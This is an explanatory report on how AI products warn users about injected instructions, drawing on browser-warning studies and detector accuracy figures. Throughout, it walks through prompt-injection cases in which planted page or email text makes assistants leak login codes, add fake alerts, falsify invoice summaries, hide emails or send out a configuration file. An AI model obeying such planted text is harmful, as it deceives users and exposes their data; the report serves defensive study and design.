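# Warning banners for injected instructions in AI assistants, and what research on security warnings predicts about them

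## Background: injected instructions, security warnings and the click-through rate

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot can read a person's email, files and web pages and answer questions about them. Anyone who can email that person or comment on a page they visit can therefore give the assistant text to read. *Injected instructions* are text planted in an email, file or web page so that an assistant reading it obeys the attacker. Security researchers also call the attack *indirect prompt injection*. It is indirect because the attacker relies on the user to give the material to the assistant and types nothing into it.

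Some products now tell the user when they detect such text; Gemini, for example, shows a yellow banner. In this report, a *notice* is any message in an AI product about a security risk or a detected attack, and a *banner* is a notice in a strip or box that lets the user keep working. Most of what researchers know about how people respond to such messages comes from studies of web browser warnings and from older research on warnings for machinery, medicines and chemicals.

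### How hidden text changes a summary

When a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, software combines the messages with the user's request and passes them to a language model as a single piece of text. The model can't reliably tell the user's words from a stranger's. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib attribute a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to this problem. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's instructions. (Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.) In their demonstration, the user only pressed a button to summarize a page on the forum site Reddit. A single comment on that page then made Comet look up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's inbox and post both as a reply.

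Email adds a further difficulty, because an attacker can format a message so that the mail program displays none of the planted text but the model still receives it. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, described such an attack on Gemini. When the recipient asked for a summary of a harmless-looking email, Gemini ended the summary with a fake Google alert that the attacker had written. It told the user that someone had compromised their password and gave a telephone number to call, which the attacker had also chosen. Google had already published defenses against similar attacks reported in 2024, but Figueroa judged that the method still worked in July 2025.

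A false figure in an otherwise ordinary summary, unlike a false alert, gives a wary reader nothing to suspect. Gibney tested this kind of attack for the security company Forcepoint in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gibney built a minimal email summarizer and sent it two emails about an invoice that looked the same on screen, apart from a little extra white space in one. The summarizer processed each email ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the right contact and deadline. Every summary of the altered email left out both, and gave a wrong date and an amount more than five times the real one. None of these summaries hinted that the email contained conflicting information.

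The perfect score is not evidence of how often attacks succeed against a commercial product. Gibney deliberately left out every recommended protection and set the model's randomness to zero, which makes the ten matching results closer to one observation than to ten. The test is still good evidence of what a successful attack looks like to the person reading the summary.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation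 beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn.

Criminals have begun to use the method too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had analyzed a real campaign whose emails contained a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for the assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient would otherwise have ignored it. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a fake priority task to the summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

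An attentive user could catch some of these attacks by checking the summary against the original. That would expose Gibney's false invoice, but checking every original defeats the purpose of a summary. In other cases even the original looks clean, or the harm comes from something the assistant leaves out. In one competition scenario, an assistant was checking an inbox for urgent messages. The planted text instructed it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, so the user received a plausible list with one item missing. Most assistants that can take actions log them, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so most users see only the final answer. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if that answer gave no sign of it.

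The answer also arrives in the assistant's voice. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, which covers the same kind of attack on Copilot in Outlook and Teams, points out that the attacker's message can then look as if the system generated it. A user's learned suspicion of strange senders doesn't help here, because the message doesn't appear to come from one.

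### The three browser warnings

Browser makers faced a similar problem earlier. Their software could detect dangers that users could not see, but not always with certainty. They settled on three main warnings. This account follows *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) and describes Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox as they were that year.

A *certificate warning* (older papers call it an SSL warning) appears when the browser cannot verify a website's identity. A site that offers an encrypted connection presents a certificate, which the browser checks against a set of authorities it trusts. The check fails if someone is intercepting the connection, but also if the site's owner has let the certificate expire, installed it under the wrong name or obtained it from an issuer the browser does not recognize. The browser usually cannot distinguish an attack from a mistake by the site's owner,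 so it warns about both.

Phishing and malware warnings instead rely on Safe Browsing, Google's list of sites that trick visitors (phishing) or serve harmful software (malware). Both browsers regularly download the list. When a user tries to open a listed site, the browser checks with Google that the site is still listed before showing the warning. Mistakes on the list were so rare that Akhawe and Felt called them negligible. A person who sees one of these warnings should therefore nearly always turn back, whereas a person who sees a certificate warning may have good reason to think it false.

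All three warnings filled the page and let the user either leave or bypass the warning and proceed. The user could leave by pressing the warning's exit button, closing the window or going to another address. Bypassing took one to three clicks, depending on the browser and the warning. When a browser detected an attack with certainty, it offered no bypass.

Warnings of this sort, which halt the task until the user responds, are *interrupting warnings*, also called active warnings in the research literature. A user can ignore a *passive warning*, such as a colored icon beside the address bar, without doing anything. Some warnings fall in between, such as a message that makes a sound or moves without blocking anything. An AI banner is closer to a passive warning than to an interrupting one.

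Three measures recur in the research. The *click-through rate* is the share of warnings that users bypass to continue what they were doing. *Adherence* is the share after which they take the safe course, which equals one minus the click-through rate. *Comprehension* is whether the user can say what the threat is, what is at risk and what to do. As defined here, the first two apply only to warnings that interrupt the user. Nobody has to click past a banner, so it has no click-through rate in the browser sense. To measure whether people heed a banner, a product team first has to define the safe course and then find a way to observe it.

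### From noticing to acting

A user can fail to heed a warning for several different reasons, and the click-through rate doesn't distinguish between them. Warning researchers separate them with the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. In the version presented in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who must attend to it, understand it, hold beliefs and attitudes that favor heeding it, be motivated to comply, and then act on it. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) divide the attention stage in two, since attention must switch to the warning and then stay there long enough for the person to take in the information.

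In 2008 the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor adapted the model to computer security in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*. She added two factors that makers of products such as ladders and solvents seldom need to consider. The first is capability, since security software often asks people to do things they cannot do. The second is interference, because an attacker may block, obscure or imitate the warning. The fake alert in Figueroa's demonstration is an example of imitation.

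A warning works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Cranor applied these steps to the phishing warnings in Internet Explorer and Firefox, using a laboratory study by Egelman and colleagues, and found that some people failed to notice the warnings, some failed to understand them and some didn't believe them.

Users' failure to notice warnings was clearest with Internet Explorer's passive warning. It usually appeared a few seconds after the page had loaded and vanished if the user typed anything, so someone already filling in a form could dismiss it without seeing it. People can also stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly because of habituation, the automatic decline of attention to a repeated stimulus.

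Some participants who had never heard of phishing misunderstood the warning. They thought that the email that had brought them to the site was genuine and that the warning was a temporary fault, so they went back and clicked the link repeatedly, hoping to get through. Because they never reached the fraudulent site, they would have counted as successes in a click-through rate.

A few people were not convinced by the warning because they distrusted it, confused it with other warnings or thought the risk was small. One participant reasoned that the site could not be that bad if the browser still let people continue to it.

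At the last step, everyone who understood the warning and decided to heed it managed to do so, because leaving a web page is easy and everybody knows how. With an AI banner, users may well fail at this step. By the time the banner appears, the assistant has already read the planted text, and the user has no page to leave. The safe course might be to ignore the summary, open the original, delete the email or check whether the assistant has sent anything, depending on the attack.

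Losses at each step compound. If four in five people who reach each of the four steps get past it, only 41% of those who receive the warning act on it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a warning with no glaring fault can still fail to work on most people who receive it. Cranor describes the framework as more a checklist than a precise theory of the mind, and notes that people may skip or repeat steps.

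### The field study of 2013

Until 2013, most security specialists believed that users ignore warnings, and laboratory studies seemed to support this. In a 2006 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it, and only one could later describe its contents. Sunshine and colleagues tested 100 people in 2009 and recorded click-through rates between 55% and 90%, depending on the browser, for certificate warnings on the participants' own banks' websites.

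Akhawe, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Felt, at Google, used the telemetry systems in Chrome and Firefox, which send usage data to the browser makers from people who agree to share it. They added counters that recorded each time a user saw, bypassed or left one of the three warnings. Between late April and early July 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 warnings during normal browsing.

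| Warning | Firefox: warnings recorded | Firefox: click-through rate | Chrome: warnings recorded | Chrome: click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 2,163,866 | 7.2% | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 100,004 | 9.1% | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 10,976 | 33.0% | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

People do not ignore every warning. Users turned back most of the time at five of the six warnings, and Firefox's malware warning had the highest rate, at about 93%.

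The laboratory results had looked much worse partly because the studies tested older warnings, most of which browser makers had since replaced or reworded, sometimes because of this research. The laboratory itself also distorted behavior. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated Sunshine's experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants bypassed a certificate warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

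The telemetry also suggested that some users were reading the warnings. Chrome's certificate warning named the fault, and users bypassed it 81.8% of the time when the issuer was unknown but 57.4% when the certificate had expired. People who paid no attention would have had no reason to treat the two differently. Firefox's final dialog for bypassing a certificate warning had a box already ticked to make the exception permanent, and users who opened the dialog unticked the box 21.3% of the time.

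In Akhawe and Felt's data, users heeded most kinds of warning but bypassed about half of the warnings they saw. Applying the published rates to the counts gives something like 13 million bypassed warnings out of 25 million. The total is this high because Chrome's certificate warning made up about two thirds of the warnings recorded, and users bypassed it most of the time. It was also the kind of warning most likely to be a false alarm.

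Chrome's click-through rate for certificate warnings was more than double Firefox's, a gap of 37 points. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and used the word "untrusted", and Akhawe and Felt thought appearance contributed to the gap but doubted that it was the main cause. The extra clicks needed to bypass Firefox's warning probably mattered little, since Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's and users still bypassed them more often. Chrome also allowed no bypass on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, so its figures left out the warnings people would have been most likely to heed. That could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

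Firefox remembered exceptions, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one faulty site for good and visits another nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and the user bypasses one, a rate of 50%. Chrome shows ten and the user bypasses nine, a rate of 90%, even though the user's behavior is identical. Anyone comparing click-through rates between two products has to know how often each repeats its warnings before drawing any conclusion about wording or color.

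The study's participants had opted in to telemetry, and in Firefox they were only about 1% of users. Akhawe and Felt suspected that such volunteers click through dialogs more readily than other people, which would mean the true rates were lower. The Firefox certificate figure is the weakest of the six. It is based on fewer than 11,000 warnings, all from pre-release versions that attract more technical users, and it appears as 31.6% in one place in the paper. Chrome's malware rate is based on millions of warnings but varied by week from 11.2% to 24.9%. This is probably because Chrome also warned when a reputable site had loaded something from a listed source, such as an advertisement, and people trusted the site over the warning.

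The most serious gap is that the researchers could not tell which certificate warnings were true. Earlier work had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites set off false warnings because they were misconfigured. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate for certificate warnings therefore includes both sensible and dangerous decisions, in unknown proportions. The malware and phishing rates are safer to reason from, since nearly all of those warnings were correct.

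All six figures describe browsers of spring 2013. By then, Google was already running field experiments to improve the certificate warning that produced the 70.2% figure, and was planning to test a version of Chrome that remembered exceptions. That figure in particular should not be quoted as the rate at which people bypass certificate warnings now.

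## What AI products show their users today

Google publishes the wording of Gemini's security notices and the conditions that trigger them. Other companies use quite different messages, and some products stop attacks without telling the user.

### Gemini's banner

When someone asks Gemini to summarize emails or files, a classifier called a *detector* first checks each item for injected instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes three outcomes. If the detector flags every item, Gemini blocks the whole response. If it flags some items, Gemini leaves those out and answers from the rest. If it flags none, Gemini answers as usual.

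Content that passes the detector still goes through other defenses. Google surrounds it with reminders for the model to keep to the user's task and ignore any instructions in the material, and this step can also lead to a blocked response. Gemini also checks links against Safe Browsing, the list behind Chrome's phishing warnings. If a summary would have included a dangerous address, the user sees "suspicious link removed" instead.

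Google gives administrators of Workspace, its office software suite, the wording of two notices. "A security risk was identified and blocked" appears when all the emails or documents in a request are suspicious, or when the conversation itself contains malicious instructions. "Some content was excluded for security reasons" appears when only some of the emails or documents are suspicious.

Google illustrates the blocked case with a screenshot from Google Docs. The user has asked for a summary of a file but instead sees a yellow banner, a statement that Gemini has removed its response, and a "Learn more" link.

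Neither text identifies the email or file, explains the problem or recommends anything. Google uses the broad term "security risk" for both suspicious links and injected instructions, so a user can't tell from the notice which of them Gemini found.

The link leads to a Help Center article in which Google explains what prompt injection is and that Gemini in Workspace may use only some of the user's content, or none of it. Google then gives general advice to heed warnings in other tools such as Gmail, avoid links from untrustworthy sources and be careful with files from unknown senders. It also explains how to report a phishing email, a malicious document or a bad response. The equivalent article for the separate Gemini app, *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, adds a caution about other people's shared chats and web apps but leaves out the instructions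 for reporting emails and documents.

Google tells administrators that if one email in a batch is malicious, Gemini leaves it out of the summary, but it tells users that Gemini "may not respond to your prompt for safety reasons" in that situation.

Google says it shows a notice because details of the attacks it has stopped help users "watch out for similar attacks in the future". The published texts contain no such details. A user who is told that Gemini excluded "some content" from a summary of thirty emails doesn't know which sender to distrust, and a help article written for all users can't name that sender.

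The omission matters because the email may still be dangerous to the user. The phishing emails that Barracuda analyzed, for instance, also had an attachment for the human recipient. Google says it leaves such an email out of Gemini's answer but doesn't say it removes the email from the inbox, and the advice to report these messages as phishing implies that users can still open them.

### An attack already stopped

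Three questions help to sort the notices now in use:

- Does the notice follow a detection, or does it stand permanently beside a feature?
- Has the product already removed the harmful content?
- Does the user have to decide anything?

Gemini shows its banner after it has detected suspicious content and removed it from the answer, so the user has nothing to decide. Unlike most of the 2013 browser warnings, the banner offers no way to proceed, such as a button to summarize the suspicious email anyway, so it has no click-through rate in the browser sense. A product team could count clicks on "Learn more", but a user who doesn't click has not bypassed anything, and one who does may still open the malicious attachment.

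Microsoft has a comparable notice for programmers. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced in June that the company's Defender security software would block malicious activity by AI agents running on a person's own computer, starting with two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. In Microsoft's example, an agent looks up a project's documentation and finds hidden text telling it to read a local configuration file and send the contents to an outside address. Defender inspects what the agent's tools return, recognizes the injected instructions and blocks the action.

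The user then gets two messages. According to Microsoft, one appears in the agent's window and shows what Defender blocked, why, and that the action did not run. The other is an ordinary Windows notification, which appears even if the user is working in a different window. Windows Security also keeps a record of the threat, its severity and the agent affected. This is much more information than Gemini gives in its two sentences, though programmers are also better able to use it.

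Microsoft's documentation still describes the feature as a preview that works only on devices set to receive beta updates. Organizations can also run it in audit mode, in which Defender records the attack but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to check for false alarms. The documentation mentions user notifications only for block mode.

Companies that build their own agents with Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, can have Defender block those agents' suspicious actions too. Microsoft says that when this happens, the user is told "that their message was blocked". If the planted text was in a document the agent had read, the user could easily take this as an accusation.

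### Labels that stand permanently

A *standing label* is a notice that stays on a feature whether or not anyone has detected an attack. OpenAI introduced the clearest example on February 13, 2026. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) said the same "Elevated Risk" label would appear on a short list of features in ChatGPT, OpenAI's Atlas browser and its coding assistant Codex. Most of the risk in these features comes from injected instructions. When a developer opens the setting that gives Codex internet access, the label appears with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when such access is appropriate.

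OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label has an orange warning icon, an exclamation mark inside a shield, and often a "Learn more" link. According to the current help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI offers the labeled features outside its standard representations and warranties, so the label marks both a danger to the user and a limit on what the company promises. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once the safeguards are good enough for general use.

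The label doesn't rely on a detector, so it can't miss an attack or raise a false alarm about a particular page, but it also can't help users tell a malicious page from a harmless one. Users decide earlier, when they choose whether to turn the feature on. Those who want less risk can also choose Lockdown Mode, which restricts or disables features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live web access and Agent Mode. OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode only to organizations, but began extending it to personal accounts in June.

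Microsoft shows similar warnings when people turn a feature on. In Windows, a setting that gives agents their own account and workspace is off by default, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) advises users to read about the security implications before enabling it. Anyone who tries to enable it sees a dialog warning that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device", as quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*. That wording could mean anything from a slow computer to a stolen file. As of December 2025, the setting was in preview for people who test early versions of Windows.

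The Edge browser shows a consent dialog when someone first uses Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets the assistant click, type and move between pages. Microsoft says the dialog explains how the feature works and which risks the user must acknowledge. The dialog appears only at first use, so a user who encounters an attack months later has to remember what it said.

### Requests for a decision

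Many products ask the user for confirmation just before the assistant does something risky. Gemini does this for certain actions, such as deleting calendar events. In Google's example, a user tells Gemini to delete everything scheduled for Saturday. Gemini finds three events, lists them and asks the user to confirm before deleting them.

That example involves no attacker, but Gemini's confirmation request would look much the same if it did. Gemini asks because of the type of action, without having detected an attack, so the user has to notice that the deletion came from someone else. Confirmation was still one of Gemini's defenses in April 2026, when *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) described it as something Google can adjust through a configuration update, without retraining a model.

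According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), the agent in Google's Chrome browser asks the user before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Sometimes it hands the last step to the user instead of asking permission, by stopping at a payment page and showing a button labeled "Take over task". Users can also follow a log of the agent's steps and stop it at any time.

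OpenAI's notice about unverified links has a narrower trigger. Even an attacker who can't make ChatGPT send an email may get it to open a web address containing private information, then read that information in the site's records. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 28, 2026), the company keeps an index of addresses found on the public web by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, the system either directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a dialog titled "Check this link is safe".

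In the dialog, OpenAI tells users that it has not verified the link and that the link may share data from the conversation with another site. The dialog also shows the address, so a careful user may be able to see what would leak. OpenAI advises users who notice something odd not to open the link and to ask for another source, but the dialog's two options are to copy the link and to open it. The dialog also appears for harmless pages if the crawler has never seen the address, so it does not mean that OpenAI has detected an attack.

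By March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* described a broader version that also covers searches by its Deep Research tool and bookmarks in Atlas. When the system finds that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This question is easier to answer because most people know whether they meant to share, for example, their home address.

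In Edge, Copilot pauses and asks the user whether to continue when a second model detects that Copilot may have drifted from its task, which injected instructions can cause. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), published with the first preview that October, shows an example in which Copilot tells the user that Wikipedia "might not be related to this action. Should I continue?" The user can continue or cancel. The message doesn't mention an attack, so the user has to judge from the website's name alone whether Copilot has a good reason to use the site or is following injected instructions. Microsoft's current help page for Browse with Copilot still lists this check, along with confirmations for purchases, bookings and emails.

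Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, comes closest to asking the user about a detected attack. When its classifiers find likely injected instructions in a page or email, the system warns the model first. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude is then supposed to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting. A separate classifier compares each action with the user's original request. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that when a classifier flags a risk, the system either blocks the action or pauses it for approval.

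Anthropic gives no standard wording for these questions about suspicious content. Claude presumably writes them itself after reading the attacker's text, which is a concern because attackers can already plant fake alerts in an assistant's answers. The extension's ordinary permission prompt does have fixed choices, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists as allowing one action, always allowing actions on that site, or declining. Users who choose "always" must still approve downloads and the entry of sensitive information.

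The table applies the three questions to the main notices.

| Notice | What triggers it | Is the harmful content already removed? | What does the user decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's banner | Detection of a malicious instruction or link | Yes, from the answer | Nothing |
| Defender's message about a coding agent | Detection of injected instructions | Defender has blocked the action | Nothing |
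| OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label | None; it stands permanently | No specific content is involved | Whether to use the feature |
| OpenAI's link dialog | An address missing from the public index | No | Whether to open the link |
| Edge's relevance question | Suspected drift from the task | No | Whether to continue |
| Claude in Chrome's pause | A risk flagged by a classifier | No, but the action is on hold | Whether to approve the action |
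| Confirmations in Gemini and Chrome | The kind of action or site | No | Whether to go ahead |

Only notices that pause an action and let the user proceed can have something like a browser warning's click-through rate. A high rate is not necessarily bad, since a user who asked Gemini to delete three events does nothing unsafe by confirming the deletion.

### Detections that users don't hear about

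Chrome's agent checks every page it reads for injected instructions and refuses to act on content that its classifier flags. Parker describes no message to the user when this happens. A second model blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal and makes the agent plan again. After repeated failures the agent may return control to the user, who might then learn only that the task failed.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also ignores injected instructions that it detects in files. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) describes alerts that let a company's security staff trace the file responsible, but no notice for the employee who asked the question. Copilot does explain some other gaps in its answers. In July 2026, Microsoft announced a standard message for when an organization's data protection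 policy keeps content from Copilot, because the various earlier messages had made it hard for users to understand why something was unavailable (Microsoft, 2026).

Microsoft can also remove the email before any assistant reads it. Microsoft (2026) scheduled this protection for worldwide release in early September, for organizations on its more expensive security plans. Its email filter now classes messages with injected instructions as phishing and automatically quarantines those detected with the highest confidence. Copilot never processes the quarantined messages, so it does not report an attack.

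Public descriptions of Perplexity's Comet focus on detecting injected instructions and letting users watch the agent. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* describes a classifier that scans web content while the agent works and refers uncertain cases to a larger model. The article doesn't mention any notice to the user. Comet shows its reasoning and a record of its clicks in a side panel, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. This panel is not a warning, though a user who watched it closely could notice an attack.

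### What makers have published about users' responses

No maker appears to have published figures on how users respond to a notice about injected instructions. Gavish explains that Google tests its defenses by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with a given defense switched on and then off. These tests measure whether the defense stops the attack, but not what people do after they see the yellow banner.

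The closest evidence concerns permission prompts in Claude Code, which ask a programmer to approve a command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so many of the approvals were probably right, as with Chrome's certificate warnings.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so the right answer was to refuse. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, did. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

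The testers probably looked more careless than they would be at work, because they were using an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at stake. People in laboratory studies of browser warnings took more risks for similar reasons. Anthropic was also arguing for a change that would replace most of the prompts. Still, in its data from ordinary use, 62% of programmers had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which suggests that many had stopped wanting to be asked.

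Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. Many of the plan rejections were probably about the quality of the plan, though, so the figure doesn't show that people would spot an attack in one.

These results are a reason to doubt that questions like Edge's "Should I continue?" will catch many attacks, especially if they appear often. They are much less relevant to Gemini's banner, which doesn't ask for approval. Anthropic responded by asking for approval less often. In August 2026 it made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

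## Estimating how often the banner will appear and how often it will be right

A product team can estimate how often its banner will be right from three rates. The *base rate* is the share of all items the assistant reads that contain an attack. The *detection rate* is the share of those attacks that the detector flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. Together they determine the *precision*, the share of flagged items that really contain an attack:

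precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

When attacks are rare, nearly everything the assistant reads is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

### How accurate current detectors are

Rates for web pages come from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that researchers at Perplexity and two American universities released in October. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one page that contains injected instructions and the same page without them, so a detector can't score well just by learning which kinds of site attract attacks. Most of the injections (32,187) come from live websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers left the injected text unchanged and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

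They tested 16 existing models on 18,350 of these pages, in three formats that browser agents use: the page's HTML code, a simplified text version called Markdown, and the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. They also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The detection rates in this table are calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm figures.

| Detector | Detection rate (HTML) | False alarm rate (HTML) | False alarm rate (range over three formats) |
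|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% | 1.35–7.40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% | 13.82–15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% | 19.13–21.21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% | 3.77–4.84% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the existing models but still flagged about one harmless page in seven. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which a detector can wrongly flag as attacks.

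BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same benchmark, while the other models had only a written prompt. The harmless pages may also have been easier to classify than those on the open web. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if another model judged the clean page harmless in all three text formats and as a screenshot, which would have removed some ambiguous pages.

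A team can lower the false alarm rate by making the detector stricter about what it flags, but the detector will then miss more attacks. With BrowseSafe-Guard, how many more it misses depends heavily on the format. On HTML, a stricter setting cuts false alarms to 0.83% and still catches about 97% of attacks. On Markdown, it cuts false alarms from 7.40% to 0.88%, but detection falls from about 94% to 84%.

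### A worked example

Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 web pages and 100 of them contain an attack, an assumed base rate of 1 in 1,000. At BrowseSafe-Guard's HTML rates, the detector flags 98 of the 100 attacked pages and 1.35% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 1,349. Of the 1,447 alerts, 98 are correct, a precision of just under 7%.

GPT-6 Astra's rates would give about 97 correct alerts and 14,300 false ones, a precision below 1%.

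For a banner to be right at least half the time, the false alarm rate can't be much higher than the base rate. In this example, it would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000. Catching more attacks wouldn't be enough, because catching all 100 would add only two correct alerts.

### How common injected instructions are

Researchers have now measured the base rate in several places, and in most of them it is far lower than 1 in 1,000.

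In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms for every correct alert.

Even a correct alert would often do little to help the user. Khodayari and colleagues also collected injections from two other sources, for a total of 15,387. Many came from site owners trying to disrupt or identify automated visitors, or to forbid the reuse of their content. The most common injection was an instruction to return random numbers, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets.

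The search missed attacks that used other wording, and the archive leaves out pages that require a login, so the true rate is probably higher. It may also be rising. When Google scanned several versions of the same archive, it found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though few were sophisticated. But even if the rate were 80 per million instead of 8, only about 0.6% of banners would be right.

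On GitHub, where programmers share code, anyone can post a bug report that a project's AI agent will read. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that the site hides from human readers. It found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for an AI, or about 16 per million. Most of this text came from projects coordinating their own agents. Only 43 items were attacks, about 1 in every 3.3 million examined.

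Resumes are the exception. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden content in about 1% of 196,682 resumes. In more than 90% of those cases, it was only a list of skills or similar keywords. Their figures imply that about 700 resumes per million contained hidden instructions, close to the rate in the worked example. Job applicants have an obvious motive to hide instructions, and they know software may read what they send.

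The next table applies BrowseSafe-Guard's rates on HTML to each of these base rates. The detector would perform differently on resumes or bug reports, so the table shows only the effect of the base rate.

| Material | Items with injected instructions, per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (assumed) | 1,000 | about 13,500 | 7% |
| Resumes with hidden instructions | about 700 | about 13,500 | 5% |
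| GitHub, all hidden text meant for an AI | 16 | about 13,500 | 0.1% |
| Web pages | 8 | about 13,500 | 0.06% |
| GitHub, attacks only | 0.3 | about 13,500 | 0.002% |

None of these studies covers private email, which matters most for a product like Gemini in Gmail. Injected instructions could be much more common in email than on the web, because an attacker can email a chosen victim directly but has to wait for people to visit a web page. The rate could also differ greatly between a company's finance department and a private person. A team can estimate the rate for its own users by running its detector for a few weeks without showing the banner and checking a sample of the flagged items by hand.

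### Precision in practice

Nakibly and Babo did something similar, and their results show that even a careful method can have low precision. They used one model to screen the hidden text and a stronger one to judge what the first had flagged, and removed text that came from projects' own templates. The stronger model had labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks. Reviewers read all 1,019 and confirmed 32, a precision of 3%.

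The 987 wrong labels behind that figure amount to a false alarm rate of about 7 per million items, roughly 2,000 times lower than BrowseSafe-Guard's rate on HTML. The rate was so low partly because the models only processed the 3.4% of items that contained hidden text. Precision was still poor because real attacks were even rarer than false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues had better results with resumes, where the base rate was higher. They first tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 had hidden content. One, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100 but flagged nearly everything else too, so only 0.9% of its flags were correct. For the other two, 46% and 58% of flags were correct, but they caught only five and seven of the 100. The researchers' own detector first looks for text that people couldn't see, because it is tiny or matches the background, and then uses a language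 model to check whether that text is an attempt at manipulation. About 86% of its flags were correct, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 500 harmless resumes. This suggests that a detector can gain a lot from checking how text is displayed as well as its content.

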